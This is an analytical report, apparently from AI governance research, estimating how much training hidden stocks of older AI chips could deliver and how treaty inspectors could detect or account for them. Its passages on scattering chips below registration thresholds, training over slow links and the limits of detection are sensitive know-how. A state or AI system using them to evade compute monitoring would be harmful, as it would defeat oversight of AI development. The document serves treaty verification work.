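Today's Ascends will be old chips by the time of any agreement signed around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have produced about 2.75 million of them from 2024 to 2026, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. That is 25 times the highest estimate for the first generation. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia already holds 910B and 910C chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, which is probably more than all first-generation chips combined.

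The records for these newer chips will also be harder to check. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. After that, nearly all Ascend dies would come from factories in China, and a foreign inspector could no longer check Huawei's declarations of new chips against TSMC's order books. If monitors entered those factories in 2030, they could count new chips from then on but would have to rely on Chinese records for the several years before. Delaying an agreement would therefore increase both the number of old chips and the uncertainty about them.

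Other Chinese companies add to the stock of Chinese AI chips. Chinese chipmakers together won nearly 41 percent of the country's AI server market in 2025 (Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026)). In July 2026 the computer maker Sugon exhibited what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI cards.

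### Cambricon, Hygon and smaller chipmakers

The early chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors are probably too few to matter much, and Taiwan's TSMC made many of them. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren and Enflame have all used TSMC. Records for at least some of their older chips should therefore exist outside China, as they do for the first Ascend 910.

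Cambricon's sales have grown quickly from a small base. Epoch AI considers its early accelerators, the Siyuan 290 and 370, a negligible share of the chips now in use. SMIC makes the later Siyuan 590, and sales rose from about 25,000 in 2024 to 110,000 in 2025. Cambricon reportedly aims to produce 500,000 accelerators in 2026.

Cambricon's figures are more reliable than Huawei's because Cambricon is listed on the stock market and reports how many units it makes and sells, though its reports still need some interpretation. Cambricon sold about 39,000 units of all kinds in 2024. Epoch AI subtracts its estimate of Siyuan 590 sales from that total and concludes that roughly 14,000 were small chips for cameras and similar devices. Counting every unit as a training chip would overstate the number of training chips by more than half.

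Hygon and Baidu also had accelerators by 2023. Lv and Guo rate Baidu's Kunlun 2 at 128 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, half the speed of the Ascend 910s in Cloud Brain II. They give no 16-bit figure for Hygon's first accelerator. There seems to be no reliable public count of either company's chips, and it is less clear who manufactured Hygon's.

### Can other countries make their own?

To make a modern training chip without foreign suppliers, a country needs a competitive design, a factory for advanced dies, high-bandwidth memory and a way to package the dies and memory together. China now has all four, though its memory supply is small and its factories still use foreign equipment. Patel and colleagues point out that scanners the Dutch company ASML makes for printing circuits onto wafers can produce 7 nm chips and are still legal to sell to some Chinese factories.

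The United States and South Korea are the other plausible candidates. The United States designs most of the world's training chips, and Intel and TSMC have advanced factories there. But Intel had TSMC make its Gaudi chips, which shows that owning a factory doesn't guarantee domestic production. In South Korea, Samsung makes both advanced dies and HBM, and several companies design accelerators, but the country has no large known stock of older training chips. Taiwan makes most of the dies but depends on foreign memory.

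No other country seems able to produce such chips in large numbers. A government elsewhere that wanted a reserve of older accelerators would have had to buy them, and the seller or TSMC should still have a record of how many were made.

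## How much training a hidden stock could deliver

The training compute of a hidden stock is chips × rated speed × utilization × seconds, and earlier sections give ranges for the first three. The cases below assume a run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 30 percent utilization. Google's PaLM run averaged about 30 percent on TPU v4s with downtime included, and the AxoNN tests reached 27 to 31 percent on up to 4,096 MI250Xs. The assumption is fair for those chips but generous for the first-generation Ascend 910, since PanGu-Σ's training reached only 2 to 4 percent.

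### Three stocks over 90 days

Ten thousand Ascend 910s of the fastest version:

10,000 × 320 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations

One full pod of TPU v4s:

4,096 × 275 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Every MI250X in Frontier when it opened:

37,632 × 383 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The TPU figure is the most reliable, because training PaLM took almost exactly that much compute on the same kind of chip. Frontier is too well known to hide, so its figure is an upper limit on what a very large MI250X stock could deliver. That limit is probably too high, because utilization in the AxoNN tests fell to about 17 percent on 16,384 chips. At that rate, Frontier would deliver 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

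The results change in proportion to each input. If China has 30,000 working Ascend 910s, they could do 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Ten thousand of them could do 3.0 × 10²⁵ in a year. A run can last longer than 90 days, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A competing developer can't extend a run forever, because a rival who starts later will have better chips and methods. But a state cheating on a treaty that had stopped its rivals would have less reason to hurry.

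### A pessimistic version of the Ascend case

Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 Ascends are missing or broken, and that the rest are the slower version, rated at 256 TFLOP/s. Suppose also that they reach 10 percent utilization while running, which is between PanGu-Σ's result and the 15 percent that the text researchers got on LUMI. Finally, let failures and repeated work use up 35 percent of the time, about as much as PaLM lost:

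7,000 × 256 × 10¹² × 0.10 × 0.65 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations

That is an eighth of the original figure. At the 6 TFLOP/s per chip that PanGu-Σ averaged over its whole run, the same 7,000 chips would deliver only 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as was used to train GPT-3.

Most of the uncertainty comes from utilization, whose plausible range spans more than a factor of ten. Losing 3,000 chips, by comparison, cuts the total by 30 percent. An inspector judging what a stock of Ascends could do would learn more from a good test of one cluster than from a more exact count of the chips.

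### Compared with the largest training runs

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use to train their best models. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Informal estimates for the largest models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, are around 1.3 × 10²⁷. That is plausible, since 200,000 H100s training in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization would perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

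GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is a more familiar yardstick, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵.

| Stock | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of GPT-4 | Share of a 1.3 × 10²⁷ run | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Ascend 910s | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 | 0.6% | 3,200 |
| Ascends, pessimistic | 9 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.07% | 1,800 |
| One TPU v4 pod | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.13 | 0.2% | 1,100 |
| All of Frontier | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 | 2.6% | 14,600 |

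The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the Frontier case is a little over two years behind the largest runs of 2026, and the Ascend case is about three years behind. A run the size of the Frontier case could still train a capable model. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, took about as much compute, 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

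The gap in speed between old and new systems is larger than their difference in age suggests. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the largest data center of December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. It could therefore match Frontier's 90 days of work in two or three days. Its owner could test many ideas while the operator of a stock of old chips waited for one result.

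These stocks are a tiny share of the world's AI chip capacity. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Including other makers, the total was about 20 million. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the total is probably 40 to 50 million now. Even Frontier has only about 0.03 percent of that, or half that share by Epoch's 8-bit measure.

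### When the chips are scattered

All of these figures assume that the chips are together on a fast network. Ordinary training combines the corrections from every chip after every batch, which is far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train over typical home connections, which upload 60 megabits per second.

A method called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site starts with a full copy of the same model and trains it alone, on its own text, for up to several hundred steps. It then sends only the change in its parameters. The system averages the changes from all the sites, applies the average to the model as a single update, and starts the next round from the updated model. If the sites exchange changes every 500 steps, they send a five-hundredth of the data they would send by exchanging after every step.

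The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same arithmetic. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about 6:

penalty ≈ 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

If a state split 10,000 Ascends between 20 sites of 500, the penalty would be a factor of 1.8, making the 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations worth about 4.2 × 10²⁴. Split into 1,250 separate servers, they would be worth only 1.9 × 10²⁴, and no server could hold a model of more than 16 billion parameters. The trend is only a rough guide beyond eight sites, but moderate scattering seems to reduce useful training much less than poor utilization does.

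#### A 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet

The best recent test of training over slow links used new chips. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens across up to 20 sites, most of which had eight Nvidia B200s each. Sites could join or leave during the run, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round.

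The sites exchanged results every 30 steps and compressed them heavily. From each block of 4,096 corrections, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Uncompressed, each correction would take 32 bits:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times less data

Each site kept most of what it hadn't sent and added it to the next round, so small corrections could build up until they were large enough to send.

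Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. The figure was 82 percent in INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet with 14 sites and a much smaller model.

The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated download limit of 500 megabits per second. Each site's compressed corrections come to about 2 GB, so downloading them from 19 other sites would take about ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each chip instead of each site. If it applied to each site, the chips would have spent only about 60 percent of the time computing.

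The finished model did about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on some common-sense tests.

Repeating this run on Ascend 910s at 30 percent utilization would take fewer than 900 chips across twenty sites and about 70 days, including communication time. The batch sizes and times imply that each B200 delivered about 530 TFLOP/s. An Ascend 910 at 30 percent utilization delivers 96, so about 44 could replace the eight B200s at one site. Their 1.4 TB of memory would just hold the model, which needs 1.15 TB before any working data. At PanGu-Σ's utilization of 3 to 4 percent, the same job would need about 6,600 to 8,800 chips.

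The whole run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, well short of the amount used to train GPT-4. But slow links hold back old chips less than new ones. A slower chip spends longer computing between exchanges, so communication takes up a smaller share of the total time.

#### Work that needs little communication

A state could download a model with published parameters, rather than train one from scratch, and improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts. Different machines can do this separately, because each needs only a copy of the model that is at most a few training steps out of date.

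Epoch AI describes one such project, INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines produced attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. These machines used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

Generating text for reinforcement learning also suits old chips better than their rated arithmetic speed suggests, because it depends mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory. The MI250X reads memory at 3.2 TB/s, close to the H100's rate, although its rated arithmetic speed is only 0.39 times the H100's. A total based on operations per second would therefore understate what a stock of MI250Xs could contribute to reinforcement learning.

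### When the chips are mixed

A reserve built from whatever was available might contain chips from several makers, with different software and amounts of memory. The usual way to combine them is to give each type some of the model's layers and pass the data from one group of chips to the next. The slowest group then limits the speed of training.

Splitting a model across different types of chip can waste much of their capacity. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) describes training a 32-layer model on chips from two makers. One type was nearly twice as fast in practice but had 32 GB of memory instead of 64. Dividing the layers by speed gave the fast chips 21, and they ran out of memory. Dividing them by memory gave the fast chips only eight, and they sat idle for 59 percent of each cycle. The mixed system delivered 35 percent of the combined output of the two types running separately, which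 was less than the slower chips achieved alone.

Meng and colleagues let the chips with little memory delete and recompute more intermediate results, while the others keep theirs. A program searches for the best combination. The researchers tested this method on small clusters and only simulated the versions with 40 and 60 chips.

*H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, run at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The researchers trained a 100-billion-parameter model on chips from several unnamed makers and compared the mixed system's speed with the sum of the speeds each chip type reached alone.

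| Chips | Types | Batch (million tokens) | Speed compared with the separate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 3 | 2 | 90% |
| 768 | 3 | 6 | 109% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 2 | 77% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 8 | 104% |

The results above 100 percent are possible because the chip types had different weaknesses. In one mixture, chips with 96 GB of memory handled the early layers, which need more memory. Faster chips with 64 GB handled the later layers and no longer had to delete and recompute intermediate results, as they did when training the model alone. Larger batches also helped, but a developer can't always use them without harming the model. The 77 and 90 percent figures are probably the safer guide for a state that wanted to keep its batch size fixed.

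Nearly equal chips are much easier to combine. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected eight Nvidia H200s to eight AMD MI325Xs and reached 94 to 98 percent of the Nvidia system's throughput, presumably per chip. But the AMD chips alone were only 3 to 8 percent slower than Nvidia's, and the test lasted 500 steps. Training often froze during development, even though both types were current products. Hu and colleagues work for Zettabyte AI, which has an interest in showing that the method works.

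| Experiment | Chips | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidin and colleagues | Up to 160 | Ordinary internet links | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Meng and colleagues, poor split | Small cluster | Two makers | 35% of separate total |
| Tang and colleagues | 768 to 1,024 | Three or four types, fast network | 77% to 109% of separate total |
| Hu and colleagues | 16 | Two makers, fast network | 94% to 98% of Nvidia's throughput |

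None of these experiments used the older chips, and none tested a mix of makers' chips over slow links. A state with mixed chips and slow links might do better to keep each maker's chips at separate sites, train a full copy of the model at each site, and combine the results with DiLoCo. Chips from different makers would then never have to exchange data within a layer or a training step.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), Google tested something close to this by dividing a training run between eight groups of chips from two TPU generations. The slowest group was 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team deliberately added more variation. The system spent 84 percent of its time on useful work when every group had to wait for the others, and 100 percent when the groups could continue without waiting.

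Not waiting at all made the model worse, however. Its average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. A short grace period for collecting updates from slightly slower groups raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0. The model had only 2 billion parameters. Both chip generations also used Google's own software, so the test is better evidence for combining different TPUs than for combining TPUs with Ascends.

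### Failures without spares

Douillard and colleagues simulate chips that each fail once a year, a rate they call aggressive. At that rate, a run on 10,000 chips would fail every 53 minutes. If recovery took ten minutes, the chips would be making progress 84 percent of the time. If old chips failed twice as often, that would drop to about 72 percent. The doubling is only an illustration, because there seems to be little public evidence on how often these accelerators fail after years of use or storage.

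Splitting a run into independent groups limits the damage from failures. In a simulation of 150,000 chips, useful time rose from 88 percent with one group to 98 percent with eight. A state that scattered its chips for other reasons would get some of this benefit, since a failure at one site would not stop training at the others.

Chips that fail permanently have to be replaced from the stock itself, because nobody makes these models any more. Even if a tenth of the chips died each year, a 90-day run would lose only about 2.5 percent of them. Losses before the run starts could be greater. If 5 percent of the chips were dead and spread at random, only about two thirds of the eight-chip servers would have all their chips working (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Technicians could combine parts from damaged servers, but each repair would use up a potential spare. Network cards, power supplies and cooling pumps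 can also fail, and a missing pump could disable many working chips.

### Does an old stock still matter?

The older chips matter less each year because world capacity is growing so fast. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, a fixed stock's share falls by 94 percent in three years. The highest estimates for all the older chips, including the Ascend 910, add up to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of new TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom ships as much capacity as the entire older stock about every three weeks.

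If somebody could bring all those chips together and run them at 30 percent utilization for 90 days, the chips would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. That is slightly less than the computation used in one of the largest training runs of 2026, and no state has all of the chips. Without a treaty, a government with ambitions in AI would buy or rent new chips and ignore the old ones.

A treaty that halted growth would undercut this argument. Once chip production stopped, the old stock's share of world capacity would shrink only as chips failed. And if monitors controlled nearly all the new chips, a hidden stock should be compared with what everyone else was allowed to train, rather than with world capacity. The draft treaty would limit each run to 10²⁴ operations. The TPU pod could reach 2.6 times that limit, the 10,000 Ascends 7.5 times and Frontier 34 times. Even in the pessimistic case,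 the Ascends come within 10 percent of the limit.

The reply is convincing, but it applies to every hidden chip, and many of those may be newer. Scher and colleagues' lowest estimate for H100s smuggled into China is 100,000. Those would do 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about 31 times as many as the Ascends. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals, so a count based on such figures could omit them too. Old chips would matter most in a country that had few newer ones to hide, or after inspectors had found the newer ones.

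#### Better algorithms

Training methods could keep improving during a halt on chips, which would let a fixed stock achieve more. A commonly used estimate is that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. If that continued, the Ascends' 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations could achieve after one year what takes 2.3 × 10²⁵ today, and after three years what takes 2.0 × 10²⁶. At that rate, an operator could gain more by waiting a year for better methods than by doubling the number of chips.

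In one modest example, Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with 57 percent of the compute, despite being trained over slow links. Lidin and colleagues think data and training recipe explain most of the differences in scores, and both would carry over to older chips.

Other improvements would not carry over so easily. Neither a TPU v4 nor an MI250X gains any speed from 8-bit training, for example. Mixture-of-experts models like PanGu-Σ need less arithmetic for a given quality, but they need more memory and more bandwidth between chips, which a cluster of Ascend 910s lacks. Developers design their methods for the chips they have, and fewer of them work with these older chips each year. The threefold figure is therefore probably too high for a stock of old chips, unless its owner had engineers who could adapt each new method to them.

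## Whether outsiders could detect or account for such a stock

No state seems to have been publicly caught with a hidden stock of TPUs, MI250Xs or first-generation Ascend 910s. Either no such stocks exist or outsiders have missed them. The closest evidence concerns newer chips. Huawei obtained millions of dies from TSMC after 2020 through intermediaries, and smugglers took large numbers of Nvidia chips into China. Outsiders learned of both late, and their estimates of the totals still vary widely.

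### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since September 2020. But unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) say it later made dies for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo that matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Huawei used shell companies to place its orders.

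Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million, and Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. The CSIS figure is a minimum, so the estimates may not conflict. But at the 910B's top rating of 400 TFLOP/s, the difference between 2 million and 2.9 million dies would equal about 360,000 H100s, more than the highest estimate for all the TPU v4s Google ever received.

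In October 2024, the public learned that TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Until then, reports had attributed the chip to SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* considered the innocent explanation that Huawei was using up stock from before the 2020 cutoff, but found it hard to believe because Huawei was reportedly selling more than half a million of the chips that year. The die itself is stronger evidence against this explanation, because it is much too large to be left over from the first generation.

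TSMC may have noticed a problem itself. DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reports that TSMC said it had alerted the US authorities after receiving a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC says it warned the US and Taiwanese authorities that October. The Ascend 910B had first appeared in technical documents two years earlier. By the time anyone gave a public warning, Huawei had probably received most of the dies.

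The response was fairly quick after that. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips that could be used for AI and were made with 7 nm or more advanced processes. In January 2025, the department put Sophgo on its restricted trade list and issued the Foundry Rule, which in effect limits advanced chip orders to approved customers. By April, the department was considering fining TSMC more than $1 billion.

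None of this recovered the dies. In October 2025, a year after the first teardown, TechInsights was still finding TSMC's dies in Huawei's newer 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). CSIS thought the new rule would probably shut Huawei out but warned that an approved company might still be tempted to order on its behalf. In June 2026, two US senators asked for tighter rules on manufacturing chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). A House member also wanted the government to enforce the existing rule on checking customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

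TSMC presumably knew exactly how many dies it had made for Sophgo, but it was wrong about where they were going. That is mildly encouraging for counting first-generation Ascend 910s, because Huawei ordered those chips in its own name and TSMC's total should be sound. But TSMC's records end when the chips leave the factory. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) reports that the company warned investors that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into how customers use its chips. TSMC is very unlikely to know which building a chip from 2020 is in today.

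Buyers can also resell equipment long after a legitimate sale. CSIS's sources say two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American chipmaking tools after telling the sellers they would use the tools only for less advanced chips. They left some of the tools idle, then sold them to SMIC in a deal completed in early 2025. Owners could resell old accelerators inside a country in the same way, and the original sales record would still list the first buyer.

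### What smuggled Nvidia chips suggest

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is over 40 percent more than the highest estimates for all the older non-Nvidia chips combined. (Epoch AI converts by 8-bit speed, which makes little difference for recent Nvidia chips.)

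Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts with chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations. Two cases, involving Supermicro servers and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of that total. Epoch AI reduces the figure for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then increases it for undetected smuggling. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sold.

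The correction for undetected smuggling affects the estimate most. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power was detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It bases this partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a lot of computing power can move unnoticed, but weak evidence of exactly how much.

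Megaspeed shows how chip accounting might work in practice. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips missing

A treaty body would do the same subtraction for old chips. The gap needs explaining, but it doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

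An investigation can take years. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June with Singaporean police, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, even though the records were recent, the manufacturer cooperated and the host government was willing to help.

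Old chips that are already installed would leave fewer traces than smuggled ones. Smugglers have to find customers, which exposes them to journalists. Epoch AI notes that schemes run entirely by the eventual user are harder to observe. A government that kept its own Ascend 910s would not need to advertise, cross a border or pay a broker. A detection rate of one in four may be too optimistic for such a stock.

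On the other hand, many of the older chips were first installed at publicly known sites. Chinese cities advertised their Ascend centers and American laboratories published the size of their supercomputers, whereas buyers of smuggled chips had good reason to keep their purchases secret. Inspectors looking for older chips would often know where to start, and would mainly have to find out what happened to the chips afterwards.

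### Which groups of old chips would count

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to register any group of AI chips with more combined computing speed than 16 H100s. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are working together over a network, or have links between servers that total more than 25 gigabits per second. The draft's definitions cover AI chips made with 28 nm or more advanced processes, which include all the older chips. The draft also lists "every supercomputer" as an example, so Frontier and LUMI would have to register.

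MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) proposes that the draft also cover any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The draft already prohibited spreading thousands of chips across many small groups and training over the internet, but an inspector who found one small group would have trouble proving it belonged to a larger operation. Based on simulations, MIRI expects the memory limit to nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many sites.

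Each limit can be converted into a number of chips. For the fastest Ascend 910:

15,840 TFLOP/s ÷ 320 = 49.5, so 49 chips can stay unregistered under the speed limit

1,280 GB ÷ 32 = 40 chips under the memory limit

The table does the same for the others.

| Chip | Largest unregistered group, speed limit | Largest unregistered group, memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 344 | 80 |
| TPU v3 | 128 | 40 |
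| TPU v4 | 57 | 40 |
| AMD MI100 | 85 | 40 |
| AMD MI250X | 41 | 10 |
| Gaudi 1 | No published rating | 40 |
| Gaudi 2 | 36 | 13 |
| Ascend 910 (first generation) | 49 to 61 | 40 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 |

The memory limit is stricter for every older chip. Under the speed limit alone, Google could leave a complete TPU v2 pod off the register, because its 256 chips together are slower than 12 H100s. But the pod has 4,096 GB of memory, more than three times the new limit. Gaudi 1 can also be classified by its memory, whereas classifying it by speed requires a test.

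The gain is much smaller for the Ascend 910, which has less memory relative to its speed than most of the other older chips. Splitting 10,000 of the fastest Ascends into unregistered groups would take at least 205 groups under the speed limit and 250 under the memory limit. For 10,000 MI250Xs, the number would rise from 244 to 1,000. MIRI's fivefold increase therefore doesn't apply to the chip China is most likely to have.

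A single group below either limit poses little danger. Forty Ascend 910s at 30 percent utilization would need about eight years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The limits matter because of what many such groups could do together, but checking a group against any such limit cannot reveal whether it belongs to a larger one.

The wording of the memory limit could also cause trouble. MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, but the revised definition says "accelerator memory". The two phrases are equivalent for the older chips, which all use high-bandwidth memory. But only "accelerator memory" covers the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 that uses a slower type, so it seems safer. Even that phrase leaves out the ordinary memory in the servers, where Huawei kept most of PanGu-Σ's parameters.

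Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips, so a few dozen old Ascends in a university would fall outside their report's scope. Scher and colleagues would require registration for most groups of chips that size, which would give inspectors far more places to check.

#### Deadlines for finding them

Scher and colleagues give states 120 days to find, list and consolidate every covered group. The register would include each group's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers where available, and network connections. But in an appendix to the draft, they expect the search to take much longer for small groups. Authorities would have to find groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, and more than 100 by day 100. The rest could take two years.

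Frontier would be due on day one. A full TPU v4 pod and Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain II are each just over 1,000 H100-equivalents, so they would be due by day 10. The nine early Chinese city centers were far smaller, originally about 40 to 300 H100-equivalents, and four were small enough for the two-year category. Most have probably grown since, but if a center has moved its original Ascends elsewhere, those chips could be among the last anyone looks for.

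### How exact the count has to be

A count of old chips is useful only if its margin of error is smaller than the number of chips needed for a violation. The table shows how many chips would be needed to perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 30 percent utilization. The stocks are round numbers chosen from the plausible ranges.

| Chip | Chips needed | Illustrative stock | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
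| TPU v4 | 1,560 | 400,000 | 0.4% |
| AMD MI250X | 1,120 | 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Gaudi 2 | 990 | 50,000 | 2.0% |
| Ascend 910, fastest version | 1,340 | 30,000 | 4.5% |

To rule out a violation by counting alone, inspectors would have to account for 99.6 percent of Google's TPU v4s. They could miss a larger share of the Ascends, especially if those chips perform as badly as they did on PanGu-Σ. At 4 percent utilization, a violation would take about 10,000 Ascends, a third of the illustrative stock.

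The number of chips that failed before the agreement could easily exceed these margins. If 5 percent of the Ascends had failed each year for six years, about a quarter of the 30,000, or nearly 8,000, would be gone. Under the draft treaty, broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. That rule can work for chips that fail after the agreement, but nobody issued certificates for those that data centers threw away in 2023. A state could report such losses truthfully but be unable to prove them, or it could report losses that never happened.

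Nuclear inspectors call this kind of gap "material unaccounted for" and try to keep it small by measuring regularly from an agreed starting point. Older chips have no such starting point, so the first count would have to rely on several kinds of evidence, each of which can miss different things.

### Manufacturers' records

TSMC's wafer counts are the best place to begin, but they set only an upper limit. Some dies fail as late as packaging, when the manufacturer joins them to their memory. CSIS's sources say only about 75 percent of Huawei's 910Cs survived that step. Applied to the TSMC dies, that would mean:

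2.9 million dies ÷ 2 per chip × 0.75 ≈ 1.09 million working chips

An inspector who didn't know the survival rate could be wrong by more than 300,000 chips. The first Ascend 910 used a single compute die, so its losses may have been smaller, but Huawei would have to supply the figure.

The companies that sold or kept the chips also have records. AMD could say who first bought its MI100 cards, but not who has them now. Outsiders could check Google's records of its older TPUs against little except the orders its suppliers placed with TSMC.

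Serial numbers could reveal chips missing from these records. If a company numbered its chips in order and declared only some of them, inspectors could ask about the missing numbers. This wouldn't work if the company had deliberately skipped numbers or the owner could replace the labels.

#### When SMIC made the chip

Inspectors would have no foreign order books to check against Chinese records of SMIC-made chips, so they would need indirect evidence such as sales of imported memory.

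Teardowns offer another way to estimate the total, as long as some of the chips contain TSMC's dies. Suppose inspectors took apart a representative sample of second-generation Ascends and found TSMC dies in 60 percent of them. If TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies:

2.9 million ÷ 0.6 ≈ 4.8 million dies in total

The remaining 1.9 million would have come from SMIC. The calculation assumes that Huawei has used all of TSMC's dies and that the sample isn't biased. A state that chose which chips to hand over could easily bias the sample.

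This method won't work for much longer. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to depend much more heavily on SMIC. Once TSMC's share is close to zero, its records will be almost useless for estimating the total.

The oldest Chinese chips are therefore easier to account for, at least at the point of manufacture, than the faster and far more numerous ones SMIC makes now.

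### Declarations and inspections

Arms control treaties often begin with declarations. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons under START I in 1991, then carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for their register. An older precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, listed by name the warships that countries had to scrap.

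The supercomputers Frontier, LUMI and HPC6 have known locations and published specifications, so a declaration that left one out would be obviously false. Missing MI100 cards would be much harder to detect because they can sit in ordinary servers.

A visit would settle many doubts about a declared site. Scher and colleagues note that a large data center is unmistakable from the inside. MIRI says inspectors could also check the chips for tampering and install cameras almost immediately, because both methods use existing technology. The inspectors would have to look at the chips themselves, not just the racks, because a center that had replaced its first-generation Ascends with newer ones might still match its advertised speed, and only the part numbers would show the change.

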